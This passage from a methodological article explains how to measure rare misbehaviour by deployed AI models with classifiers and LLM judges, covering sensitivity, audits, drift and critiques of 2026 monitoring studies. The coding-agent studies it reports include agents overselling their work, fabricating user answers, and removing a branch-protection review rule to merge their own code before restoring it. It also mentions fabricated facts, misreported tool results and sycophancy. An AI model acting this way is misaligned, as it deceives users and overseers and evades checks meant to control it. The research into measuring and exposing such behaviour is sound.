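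The five confirmed cases also set a minimum for prevalence in those conversations, however many others the classifier missed. There is no similar shortcut for the misses, so showing that they make up at most 5 per 100,000 of the unflagged conversations takes about 60,000 labels, none of which turns up a miss. Even then, the classifier might have caught only half of the cases. For a behaviour at 1 in 200,000, the rarest that OpenAI expects its simulations to measure, it would take about 600,000 labels.

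### A production check that flagged nothing

An automated check can flag nothing even when defects are present. Zhang and colleagues studied a coffee chatbot whose check passed all 100 test conversations despite 23 defects. A program generated the conversations in English and Mandarin, each with five to nine user messages. People then read the full transcripts and the chatbot's actions, and recorded a problem only if it recurred.

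In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automated system had captured two of them, a sensitivity of 22% (interval 6% to 55%). In the batch of 100 conversations, sensitivity was 0% (interval up to 14%). Judging by the conversation numbers, the first batch appears to be part of the second, in which the check flagged nothing. The two captured problems may therefore have come from the judge's separate log of low scores, so the 22% and the 0% probably measure different parts of the system.

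Zhang and colleagues trace most of the failure to how the system used its judge. The judge scored whether the agent understood the user's intent, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. It had no category for errors such as losing track of the shopping cart or ignoring the user's confirmation of an order. The check that could block a release didn't use these scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

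In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. By a keyword count, 114 of the notes described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, and the judge had recorded 113 of those under brand tone. None led to a failed check. The study doesn't report how many of the notes were correct, so we can't tell from it how well the judge detects defects. But the results show that evaluators need to test the final verdict, as they do with judges that combine several smaller decisions.

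The paper concludes that a near-zero flag rate is weak evidence of the true defect rate, which is right when nobody has measured the classifier's sensitivity. After 100 conversations without a flag, the rule of three would put an upper limit of about 3% on the flag rate, but not on the defect rate, because the classifier may miss defects. If independent evidence showed that the classifier catches at least half of all defective conversations, the same result would limit the defect rate to about 6%. The classifier's sensitivity on the coffee brand's customers may also differ from its sensitivity in the study, because the program generated more of the long, complicated orders that the classifier handles worst.

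Human annotators missed defects too. Two annotators independently labelled 80 conversations and agreed with a kappa of 0.61. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, with eight in common. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one of them had overlooked a real defect.

### Ways to find more of the misses

| Method | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
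| A third, unlike detector | That A and B share at least a certain number of misses | How many misses remain |
| User reports | That certain kinds of miss occur | How often they occur |
| Planted positives | The share of planted cases that A catches | Sensitivity to real cases unlike the planted ones |
| A larger random audit | An upper limit on the number of misses | A low limit for very rare behaviour at a reasonable cost |

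A third detector should work differently from the first two. It could be a keyword search, a program that compares the agent's report with its log, or a judge that is shown how the shopping cart changed between messages. A smaller model is another option, since Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier and open-weight judges. However, the open-weight judges were right only about two-thirds of the time, and a judge that guessed would also make unrelated errors. A low correlation is therefore useful only if the detector also finds real cases.

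Suppose a third detector flags 500 of the agreed negatives and people confirm that 60 of them are positive. A has missed at least 460 cases in total, so its sensitivity is at most about 75%. Checking the other 96,500 agreed negatives still requires labelling almost as large a random sample as before.

Evaluators who use several detectors to search for misses should read every case that any detector flags, because a majority vote discards cases that only one detector finds. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of multiple-choice questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Some of the correct answers behind the 98.4% must have been lucky guesses.

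User reports can reveal kinds of failure that no detector covers. They can't show how common a failure is, because nobody knows how likely users are to report it. At Pinterest, the measured prevalence of violating content correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, and Dobi and colleagues note that some people don't report content they were looking for. Chatbot users may also be unlikely to complain about flattery, and they can't report a deception they believed.

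Evaluators can also plant conversations that they know show the behaviour and count how many the classifier flags. This requires far fewer labels than an audit. If A catches 77 of 100 planted cases, the company knows A's sensitivity to such cases to within about 8 percentage points, however rare the behaviour is in traffic. But planted cases, like other known positives, may be too blatant, and their writers may leave out forms of the behaviour that they haven't thought of. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari state the same limit for their stress tests, which give guarantees only for the kinds of change that the evaluators declared in advance.

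Evaluators also have to save the classifier's own output. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026) audited a system using 69 errors planted in 47 synthetic care records. The surviving data included people's later annotations but no separate record of the detector's output, so it was impossible to tell how many of the planted errors the detector had caught.

Planted cases can also test the human labellers. If labellers notice only a share *s* of real cases, the rule of three becomes 3/(s × n). If they notice 60% and find no positives in a sample of 100, the upper bound on the share of positives is 5% instead of 3%. The company could measure *s* by mixing planted cases into the agreed negatives and checking what share the labellers notice, then leaving those cases out of the final count.

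Only a random audit of the agreed negatives can put an upper limit on the number of misses without assumptions about what they look like. Evaluators can make the audit more efficient by sampling conversations with higher risk scores more often, as long as every conversation has some chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues report that this made violations 6 to 11 times as common in Pinterest's samples. In their simulation, however, relying too heavily on the scores made the interval almost three times as wide as relying on them moderately.

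Lawyers have long used random audits to check computer-assisted searches for relevant documents. They call the share of relevant documents in the unreviewed pile "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), many lawyers adopted a standard sample of 2,399 documents, which gives a margin of error of at most 2 percentage points. For the company, 2 points would be 1,940 conversations, more than all the cases it has estimated so far. The margin is that wide only when the share is near 50%. If all 2,399 labels were negative, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 120 conversations.

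An audit of discarded items alone can also mislead. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a 2026 comparison in which review software reported 100% sensitivity because a sample of its discards contained no relevant documents. An expert who read a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the system had sorted it, put sensitivity at 64%. The discard sample missed many relevant documents that human reviewers had wrongly rejected, because those documents were not in the discard pile. The company would make the same mistake if it labelled only agreed negatives, found no positives and concluded that A misses nothing. A also misses about 400 of the conversations that B flags, and those are not among the agreed negatives.

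The first audit labels can help determine which records to label next. In an audit of a language model's labels on LinkedIn data, *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) estimated 22 misses for every false positive after 350 audit labels, so it directed the next ones to the unflagged records. Early estimates can also be misleading. In one of the paper's synthetic tests, misses caused only 12% of the bias in the final result, but their estimated share was 45% after 400 audit labels and 21% after 1,500.

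## Comparing models and periods with the same classifier

A company may be able to tell whether a new model behaves better than the old one even if it doesn't know how many cases its classifier misses. The errors might cancel out if the classifier's error rates are the same on both models. But those rates can differ between models, and the comparison can then be wrong even when each flag rate looks plausible.

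Suppose that two models show a behaviour equally often, and that the classifier's specificity is one percentage point lower on the second.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 1% | 1% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 99% | 98% |
| Correct flags, share of all outputs | 0.90% | 0.90% |
| False alarms, share of all outputs | 0.99% | 1.98% |
| Flag rate | 1.89% | 2.88% |

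The flag rate is about 50% higher for model 2, even though the two models behave the same way. Running the classifier on more outputs doesn't remove this error. With 100,000 outputs from each model, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0.9 to 1.1 percentage points, which would make a false finding look certain. This differential error could arise if model 2 writes longer or more confident reports and the classifier mistakes some of them for overclaiming.

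An 80% chance of detecting the difference in specificity would require about 2,300 labelled negatives from each model. Labelling flagged outputs instead takes far fewer labels. People would confirm about 48% of model 1's flags and 31% of model 2's. Multiplying each model's flag rate by its precision gives 0.9% for both models. With 100 labelled flags per model, the margin of error for the difference between these rates would be about 0.3 percentage points. This method removes false alarms from the comparison but still assumes the classifier misses the same share of real cases on both models.

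### When a constant error cancels

If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, the difference between their flag rates is

f₂ − f₁ = J × (θ₂ − θ₁)

where θ is the true rate and J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The false-alarm rate cancels, so the difference has the right sign, but it is too small unless the classifier is perfect.

False alarms don't cancel in a ratio of flag rates. With the classifier used earlier to show how kappa depends on prevalence, doubling the true rate raised the flag rate by only about 30%. The ratio of flag rates matches the ratio of true rates only if the classifier raises no false alarms and has the same sensitivity on both models.

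The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same on the labelled outputs as on the outputs whose rate the correction adjusts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* justifies this assumption by the common practice of using the same judge and prompt on both sets. But even with the same judge, one model's outputs can be harder to assess than another's. Chen and colleagues leave to future work the case where error rates vary with an output's features or difficulty.

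### Sharing one set of labels between models

Fiedler tested how well a shared correction works when the assumption fails. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, assessed biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For the shared correction, Fiedler measured each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models. According to the answer key, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The table gives estimates of that difference in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

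| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

As a judge, Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. The study's definition of an error may explain part of this gap. The judges decided whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient without seeing the final answer, so rejecting thin reasoning behind a correct answer could count as an error.

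The shared correction made the comparison worse because it only divides the uncorrected difference by J. Mistral Large had a J of about 0.38 on Qwen's answers, and −12.7 divided by 0.38 is about −33. As long as J is positive, a shared correction can enlarge a wrong difference but can't reverse it. In the example at the start of this section, correcting both flag rates with model 1's error rates would give 1.0% for model 1 and 2.1% for model 2. Model 2's rate would then appear to be more than double model 1's, instead of about 50% higher.

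Fiedler derives the error that a model's corrected rate acquires when its error rates come from another model:

bias = [θ × ΔSe − (1 − θ) × ΔSp] / J

ΔSe and ΔSp are the model's own sensitivity and specificity minus the borrowed values, and J is calculated from the borrowed values. At a true rate of 1%, a difference in specificity has 99 times the effect of an equal difference in sensitivity.

Fiedler recommends checking whether a shared correction is defensible by estimating J for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. In biology, the intervals excluded zero for both judges, a clear warning against sharing the correction. In mathematics, they included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, although the models were almost tied. The confidence intervals for both of these gaps excluded zero.

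The difference in J is an even weaker check when the behaviour is rare. In the example at the start of this section, J is nearly the same for the two models (0.89 and 0.88), so evaluators should compare specificity directly. Either check needs labelled outputs from both models, which removes much of the saving from sharing. A team with those labels can use PPI++ separately for each model, although doing so overestimated the difference in Fiedler's biology test.

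### OpenAI's WildChat comparison

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compared 15 models from four AI developers, including OpenAI, where both authors work. It used 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of a free chatbot agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Each model wrote new replies to the same prompts, so differences in traffic couldn't affect the ranking.

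OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking then judged whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. Sheahan and Carroll left the definition to the judge instead of giving it a list of behaviours, because developers draw the limits of acceptable content in different places. The judge was not told which model had written each reply, but Sheahan and Carroll warn that it may still have favoured OpenAI's models, which share similar policies.

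When o3 replaced the original judge, the new ranking correlated with the first at 0.971, and only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. The ranking therefore depends little on which of these two judges is used. This is weak evidence against favouritism, however, because o3 is also an OpenAI model and may have the same biases.

A comparison with Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that generates its own test conversations, is more reassuring. Eleven models had scores from both methods, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. A strong bias towards OpenAI would probably have caused more reversals, unless Petri's scores had a similar bias. A modest bias could remain, because it would reorder only models with similar scores. None of these comparisons tests the judges against human labels.

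The study also tested the effect of hiding a model's reasoning trace, the text the model produces before its answer, from the grader. Sheahan and Carroll estimated misbehaviour rates for five OpenAI models from about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared them with the rates graders found in ChatGPT traffic. Across the misalignment categories, the estimates were wrong by an average factor of 3.6 with the trace and 4.0 without it. For concealed uncertainty, hiding the trace made the error about three times as large. Williams and colleagues, who tested fewer models, found an increase from 2.5 to 3.1 that was not statistically significant.

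These results suggest another source of differential error. Outside evaluators generally can't see a developer's raw traces. If a company graded its own models with traces and its competitors' models without them, it would probably detect more concealed uncertainty in its own. The results don't show how hidden traces would affect the ranking of the 15 models.

### Why agreement on a ranking can hide a shared bias

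In Fiedler's biology test, two judges from different developers, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, agreed on the wrong ranking. Both put Qwen well ahead of Gemma 3, although Gemma 3 was more accurate. Favouritism can't explain this, since Gemma 4 31B underrated a model from its own family.

Judges can also agree on the order of models but not on the size of the gaps between them. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 scored explanations written by four models. On task accuracy, both judges ranked Gemini first, then Claude, GPT and Qwen. But Gemini's lead over GPT was 12 points when GPT was the judge and 23 when Gemini was. The paper found no consistent favouritism across its measures, and the order is probably sound, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the judge.

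A ranking can also stay stable when the rubric changes, even if the judges are biased. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) asked eight models to rank medical answers, including their own, once with a rubric and once without. The two sets of rankings agreed on 91.5% of pairs. Without the rubric, seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers.

Evaluators measuring favouritism have to separate it from real differences in quality. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used judges from four families of open-weight models to compare answers from the same families, but no judge assessed its own answers. The Qwen judge favoured Qwen's answers over the other families' by 16 percentage points, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest. The paper therefore compared different judges on the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge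 and 54.4% from the other judges, a difference of 7.6 points. The Yi judge had looked unbiased by the first method because Yi's answers were the weakest, but it also favoured its own family by 7.6 points. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

This method can find only preferences that differ between judges. If every judge prefers long answers, the model family that writes them will look better. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives some evidence that judges share such tendencies. Language models' ratings of a response's verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. The paper points out that combining judges and reporting their agreement can't remove a bias they share. To detect a shared bias, evaluators need human labels on outputs from each of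 the models they compare.

### Comparing one period with another

A classifier's error rates can also change over time because the mix of traffic changes, even if the classifier and the model stay the same. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of negative outputs in ordinary chats and 5% in coding sessions. If coding grows from 10% to 30% of traffic, the overall false-alarm rate rises from 0.95% to 1.85%. If the true rate stays at 1% and sensitivity is 90% in both kinds of traffic, the flag rate rises from about 1.8% to 2.7%, almost the same false increase as in the comparison of two models.

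Evaluators can avoid this by comparing chats with chats and coding sessions with coding sessions, or by weighting both periods to the same mix of the two. Either method works only if the categories capture the changes that affect the classifier's error rate. A new kind of coding task, for example, could still alter the error rate within coding sessions.

Normal variation over time can also be larger than the difference between two models. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT and found that, for the median category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. They caution that OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during those periods. Even so, someone comparing one week of the old model with one week of the new one could easily mistake normal variation for an effect of the release.

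### When and how to revalidate

A team should revalidate its classifier when it starts evaluating a new model, when the rubric or the judge's version changes, and when people start using the system differently. A provider can change a judge without announcing it, so regular checks are useful even when nothing seems to have changed. The team needs a fixed set of labelled outputs to detect changes in the classifier, and fresh samples to detect changes in the traffic.

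*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to use a fixed set during continuous monitoring. The monitoring team stores outputs with their human labels and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. Because the outputs and labels never change, only a change in the judge can systematically alter the gap between its scores and the labels. If the scores of live outputs fall but the gap stays the same, the system or its traffic has probably changed. If the gap changes before an alarm about live outputs, or within a set window after it, the method attributes the alarm to the judge. A real decline at the same time would need a separate investigation.

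Li tested this by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The method identified the change of judge in all 60 runs. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to identify because it also made the live system appear to get worse, but the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

The usual approach is to repeat a significance test at the 5% level after every new observation. This raised false alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Li instead uses a running measure of evidence that limits the chance of ever raising one, however often the team checks.

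A small fixed set can miss important changes in the classifier when the behaviour is rare. If specificity fell from 99% to 98%, a set with 200 negatives would produce only about two more false alarms. The team should therefore also save a large set of unlabelled outputs with the old classifier's verdicts. Running the new version on 100,000 of them would produce about 1,000 extra flags, and people could label a sample of the outputs whose verdicts changed. Some judges give different verdicts when run twice on the same output, so the team should first run the old version twice to measure this noise.

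The fixed set can't show how the classifier handles new kinds of traffic. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to describe an unchanged judge agreeing less with people because the cases have changed. To detect this, the team needs to sample new outputs and have people label them. If the team enriches the sample, it also needs to know each output's chance of being selected.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system that checks an LLM judge against human labels every week. At least three people label each sample, and the judge passes if its performance falls within a range based on the variation between them. The range widens when people disagree more, so the judge isn't penalised for a difficult week, but a wider range can hide a real decline. If the judge fails, the team revises the judge's rubric and reviews the new version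 before using it. The judge passed every week of a large online test, but reading the samples still revealed recurring mistakes that didn't show up in the agreement scores.

| Fixed set | Fresh sample | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Same error rates | The behaviour may really have changed | Compare the corrected rates |
| No change | Different error rates | The classifier handles the new model or traffic differently | Correct each model or period with its own labels |
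| Change | Either result | The classifier has changed | Run the new version on the old outputs before comparing |

A finding of no change is weak evidence if the samples are small, so the team should report uncertainty intervals for both checks. When the classifier has changed, the team has to recalculate the older figures, as OpenAI did for some GPT-5 test results after changing its graders. If the definition of the behaviour has also changed, people must relabel the fixed set too.

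## Judging published claims about deployed systems

Because the conversations are private, outsiders can rarely repeat a developer's study of its own traffic and have to judge the published figures by what the researchers report about the traffic, the labels and the checks. Four studies from 2026 differ greatly in how well they support their claims. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, then measured the same behaviours after its release. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions, which they call disempowerment potential. Anthropic measured sycophancy in conversations about personal guidance. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers coding agents that oversell their work or evade checks on it.

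| | Williams and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues | Anthropic | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | About 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations | 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations | About 38,000 requests for guidance | 8,600 coding sessions |
| Human check of the classifier | Earlier validation, cited but not described | 50 conversations, one labeller | A small subset of verdicts | Spot checks and a small labelled set |
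| Published agreement | None in the paper | 74% exact, 96% within one level, unweighted | None in the post | None |
| Human check of unflagged items | Not described | Only in user feedback | Not described | Not described |
| Main figures | 2 to 322 flags per 100,000 turns | 0.076% severe reality distortion potential | 9% sycophantic | 1.9% and 1.8% severe, in public sessions |

### Which traffic the figures describe

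The ChatGPT figures cover a limited range of use, despite the number of conversations. Williams and colleagues used only conversations with the Thinking models of the GPT-5 series, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, OpenAI employees, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file. The figures therefore don't show how often GPT-5.4 misreports its work on an uploaded spreadsheet, for example.

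The definitions also limit what the figures cover. The most common behaviour after GPT-5.4's release was fabricating facts, at 322.3 flags per 100,000 turns. The grader counts a fabrication only if the model's reasoning indicates that the information is untrue. An invented citation doesn't count if the reasoning shows no sign of doubt, so the true rate of false statements could be far higher.

Anthropic started with a million conversations and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. Someone who asks Claude for advice every day therefore has no more influence on the 9% sycophancy rate than someone who asked once. If frequent users get sycophantic replies more often, the share of all advice conversations that are sycophantic would be higher than 9%.

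Transluce combined two very different sources: about 5,000 sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset of people working with coding agents, and about 3,600 from its own staff.

| Share of sessions flagged | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, any | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, any | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

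The post's conclusion applies the severe rates of 1.9% and 1.8% to all 8,600 sessions, but those rates describe SWE-chat alone. Across both sources, each rate is about 1.1%. The two groups of users differ so much that neither the pooled rates nor the SWE-chat rates describe coding agents in general.

One SWE-chat user also accounts for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion. Transluce suggests that this user's projects had unusually explicit review rules, which gave the agents more rules to break. Without those 41 sessions, the rate would be about 1.1%, or slightly more if the user's other sessions were removed too. Treating all 4,990 sessions as independent would give an interval of about 1.6% to 2.3%, which is too narrow for a claim about other users. If the researchers resampled whole users, as evaluators can do with replies to the same prompt, about 37% of the resamples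 would leave this user out.

The denominator of the 1.9% rate includes many coding sessions with no tests, hooks or review rules, where the agent has nothing to evade. The rate among sessions that do have a check must be higher, but the post doesn't give it.

### What 96% agreement means

Sharma and colleagues published the most detailed validation of the four. Their main classifier, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales covered the potential to distort beliefs, value judgments and actions. The other four covered circumstances that might make such distortion worse, such as the user's vulnerability or emotional attachment to Claude.

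The test of the classifier used English conversations that users had submitted as feedback, stratified by the severity that an early version of the classifier had predicted. The sample included a disproportionate number of predicted severe cases because these are rare. One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus matched the person exactly on 260 of them (74.3%) and came within one level on 337 (96.3%).

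The main text calls this high agreement and cites the within-one figure, but a high within-one figure is easy to achieve on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", so it would score 90% if 10% of the human ratings were severe. The appendix gives neither kappa nor the counts behind the percentages, so readers can't work out how far Opus exceeded this baseline.

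The within-one figure also doesn't test the label behind the paper's main result, that 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. If Opus rates a conversation severe and the person rates it moderate, the within-one figure counts this as agreement, even though it is a false positive in the published rate. The exact-match figure is more relevant, but it combines ratings across seven scales and four levels, and most of those ratings don't affect the 0.076%. Readers need the share of "severe" verdicts on this one scale that a person would confirm, and the share of severe cases that Opus rated lower.

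Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a slightly higher exact match than Opus (75.7%) but a lower within-one score (90.3%). The researchers chose Opus for its within-one score. This is a sensible way to avoid gross errors, but it gives no reason to think Opus counts severe cases more accurately.

The sample is also effectively smaller than 350 ratings, because a conversation that is hard to rate on one scale is probably hard to rate on others. With 350 independent ratings, the margin of error for the exact-match rate would be about 5 percentage points. If all seven ratings of a conversation tended to be right or wrong together, the margin would be about 12 points.

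Nobody weighted the results to match ordinary traffic. Exact agreement is probably higher there, but this wouldn't show that the severe rate is right.

The study could also have lost cases at an earlier stage, when a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened all 1.5 million conversations and passed 110,233 of them to Opus. To test the screener, the researchers ran Opus on all of a set of 5,000 feedback conversations. Haiku had discarded 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Correcting for a loss of that size would raise the 0.076% figure only to about 0.086%. However, the 12% excludes cases that both models overlook. The loss may also be different for ordinary conversations, since Haiku discarded 93% of those but 78% of the feedback conversations.

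About 1.39 million conversations never reached Opus. If only 1 in 2,000 of them had severe potential to distort beliefs, that would add nearly 700 cases to the roughly 1,140 that Opus found.

### Why the developers checked so little by hand

Much of this is due to privacy. Sharma and colleagues, like the researchers in the guidance study, could read only conversations that users had shared as feedback. They acknowledge that problematic conversations may be more common in this feedback than in ordinary traffic.

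SWE-chat is public, so Transluce had no such obstacle. Its researchers mainly wanted to avoid false accusations of severe misconduct. They had a language model, Claude Fable, draft the rubrics, ran them on 100 random sessions, and rewrote them after reading cases flagged as severe. They also compared the verdicts of the judge, Claude Opus 5, with hand labels on a small set of sessions. Then, for every session flagged as severe, they had GPT-5.6 Sol argue as strongly as it could that the agent was innocent and decide whether the verdict should stand. They read the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

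This probably removed many false alarms. Under the rubric, the judge must also answer "no" on severity whenever the evidence is missing. But 100 random sessions would have contained only one or two severe cases of each behaviour, so each round of spot checks had few to examine. GPT-5.6 Sol saw only the severe flags, so it could overturn a severe verdict but couldn't find a severe case that Opus 5 had missed. It may also have approved some of Opus 5's mistakes, since Hossain and colleagues found that these two models often make the same errors when they compare responses.

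The post reports no agreement statistic, precision or sensitivity for either rubric. The severe rates could well be too low, because much more effort went into removing flags than into finding missed cases. The much larger rates for any overselling or evasion were checked less and depend heavily on the rubric's threshold. One of the rubric's examples counts an agent that listed a menu link under "Verified working" after deploying the code, although it couldn't see the page behind the login screen. The rubric describes this as a case on which repeated verdicts would differ. The judge marked such borderline cases, but the published charts separate only severe cases from the rest, so readers can't tell how much of the 34.7% is borderline.

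Transluce published the full rubrics and the data, so another team could calculate the missing error rates by labelling 100 severe flags and a few hundred unflagged SWE-chat sessions.

### An accurate forecast doesn't validate the grader

Williams and colleagues justify their design differently, arguing that conventional safety tests use unusual prompts, overlook new kinds of failure and are easy for a model to recognise. When they asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from a test or real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations.

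The researchers therefore took real conversations with an older model and replaced its last reply with one written by the new model. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests. GPT-5 Thinking then graded the new replies, and the share it flagged for each behaviour was used to forecast how often that behaviour would occur after release. Once the new model was released, GPT-5 Thinking graded its real replies too.

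Across 20 behaviours and three releases, the forecasts and outcomes correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is evidence that the simulation resembles deployment, but it doesn't show that the graders are right, because any error they make appears in both the forecasts and the outcomes.

Suppose three behaviours each occur in 50 of every 100,000 turns, both in the simulation and after release. The graders for them differ in quality:

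| Grader | True cases per 100,000 | Forecast flags | Flags after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches a tenth of cases, no false alarms | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Perfect | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Catches every case, 450 false alarms | 50 | 500 | 500 |

The forecasts match the outcomes exactly, so the correlation is 1, although two of the three rates are wrong by a factor of ten. The apparent differences between the behaviours come entirely from the graders. Poor graders can raise the correlation, because a grader that flags too much inflates both the forecast and the outcome.

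Using the same graders twice was still the right choice for testing the simulation. With new graders after release, nobody could have told whether a mismatch came from the simulated conversations or the change of graders. The researchers also took unusual care to avoid favouring their method. They registered their hypotheses in advance, froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, and disclosed two corrections that made their results look worse.

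The correlation isn't strong evidence of forecasting skill either. Some behaviours are over 100 times as common as others, so even a crude forecast will get their order roughly right. The correlation between forecast and outcome, calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates, is about 0.88. Assuming that every behaviour would stay at its GPT-5.2 rate gives about 0.87. The registered test also gave no evidence that the simulation beat this assumption overall (p = 0.66).

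The simulation was more useful when behaviour changed. For 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. Its worst failure was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors seem to come from differences between the simulated and real software. Simulations using conversations from before and after the release differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most.

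The paper says only that OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier system cards (the safety reports it publishes with its models), citing the GPT-5 card, and doesn't repeat any precision or sensitivity figures. That card dates from August 2025, so it can't have covered every grader in the study. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, which ChatGPT users received in November 2025, and the definitions of the other misaligned behaviours are refined versions of a list from December. A reader would need error rates for the grader versions that produced the published figures.

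### Ranking claims by the evidence they need

The studies are still useful despite these gaps, because a poor classifier weakens some claims less than others. This table lists the claims from least to most demanding.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The behaviour occurs | One case that people have confirmed |
| It has become more or less common | Labels from both models or periods, or a change too large for classifier error to explain |
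| Its rate has a certain order of magnitude | Rough limits on precision and sensitivity |
| It occurs at a particular rate | Random or weighted labels from the same traffic, with an interval that includes classifier error |
| It doesn't occur above a certain rate | A large sample and a tested ability to recognise every relevant form |

### Existence

A single confirmed case shows that a behaviour occurs, whatever the classifier's error rates. Transluce easily meets this standard. In one session, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a software project, but its broken question tool returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a specific decision for each and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user then asked where the answers had come from. In another session, an agent removed the review requirement from a protected branch, merged its own unreviewed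 code, and restored the requirement. Readers can check such cases against the transcripts.

Private conversations make it harder to show outsiders that a harm exists. Sharma and colleagues describe users who sent messages drafted by Claude and immediately regretted it. The published descriptions are a language model's summaries of groups of conversations, and the researchers noticed that such summaries weren't always faithful to the originals. However, they also found a handful of real examples in the feedback data, which they had permission to read. These examples are good evidence that such harm occurs, although readers have to trust the researchers' account of them.

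The summaries also revealed a classifier error. One scale was meant to detect users who treat Claude as an authority over them, but in some of the flagged conversations users did the opposite and required Claude to call them "Master". This role was the second most common in the groups the researchers analysed, so the scale's flag rate probably overstates how often users submit to Claude.

### Direction of change

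Changes in a classifier's errors are less of a concern when the measured change is very large. Flags for ChatGPT misstating what its tools had done, or inventing results from them, rose from 65 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 206.8 with GPT-5.4. If sensitivity didn't change, precision would have had to fall to less than a third of its earlier value to explain the whole rise. That is possible, but reading 100 flags from each model would probably show whether it did. Flags for concealed uncertainty rose only from 244.0 to 246.8, which a tiny change in the classifier's errors could explain.

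The simulation's success at predicting direction doesn't rule out such grader errors. Among the disallowed-content behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But if GPT-5.4 writes in a style that the grader mistakes for misconduct, the grader would flag the simulated replies too, because GPT-5.4 also wrote those. The simulation would then correctly predict a rise in flags even if misconduct had not risen.

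Sharma and colleagues report that disempowerment potential became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The rates also rose within riskier subjects, so the increase wasn't only because people were discussing those subjects more. But the kind of people who send feedback may have changed, or users may have become more willing to disclose personal problems. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any particular model. They also don't report human labels by month, which would show whether the classifier was equally accurate on early and late conversations.

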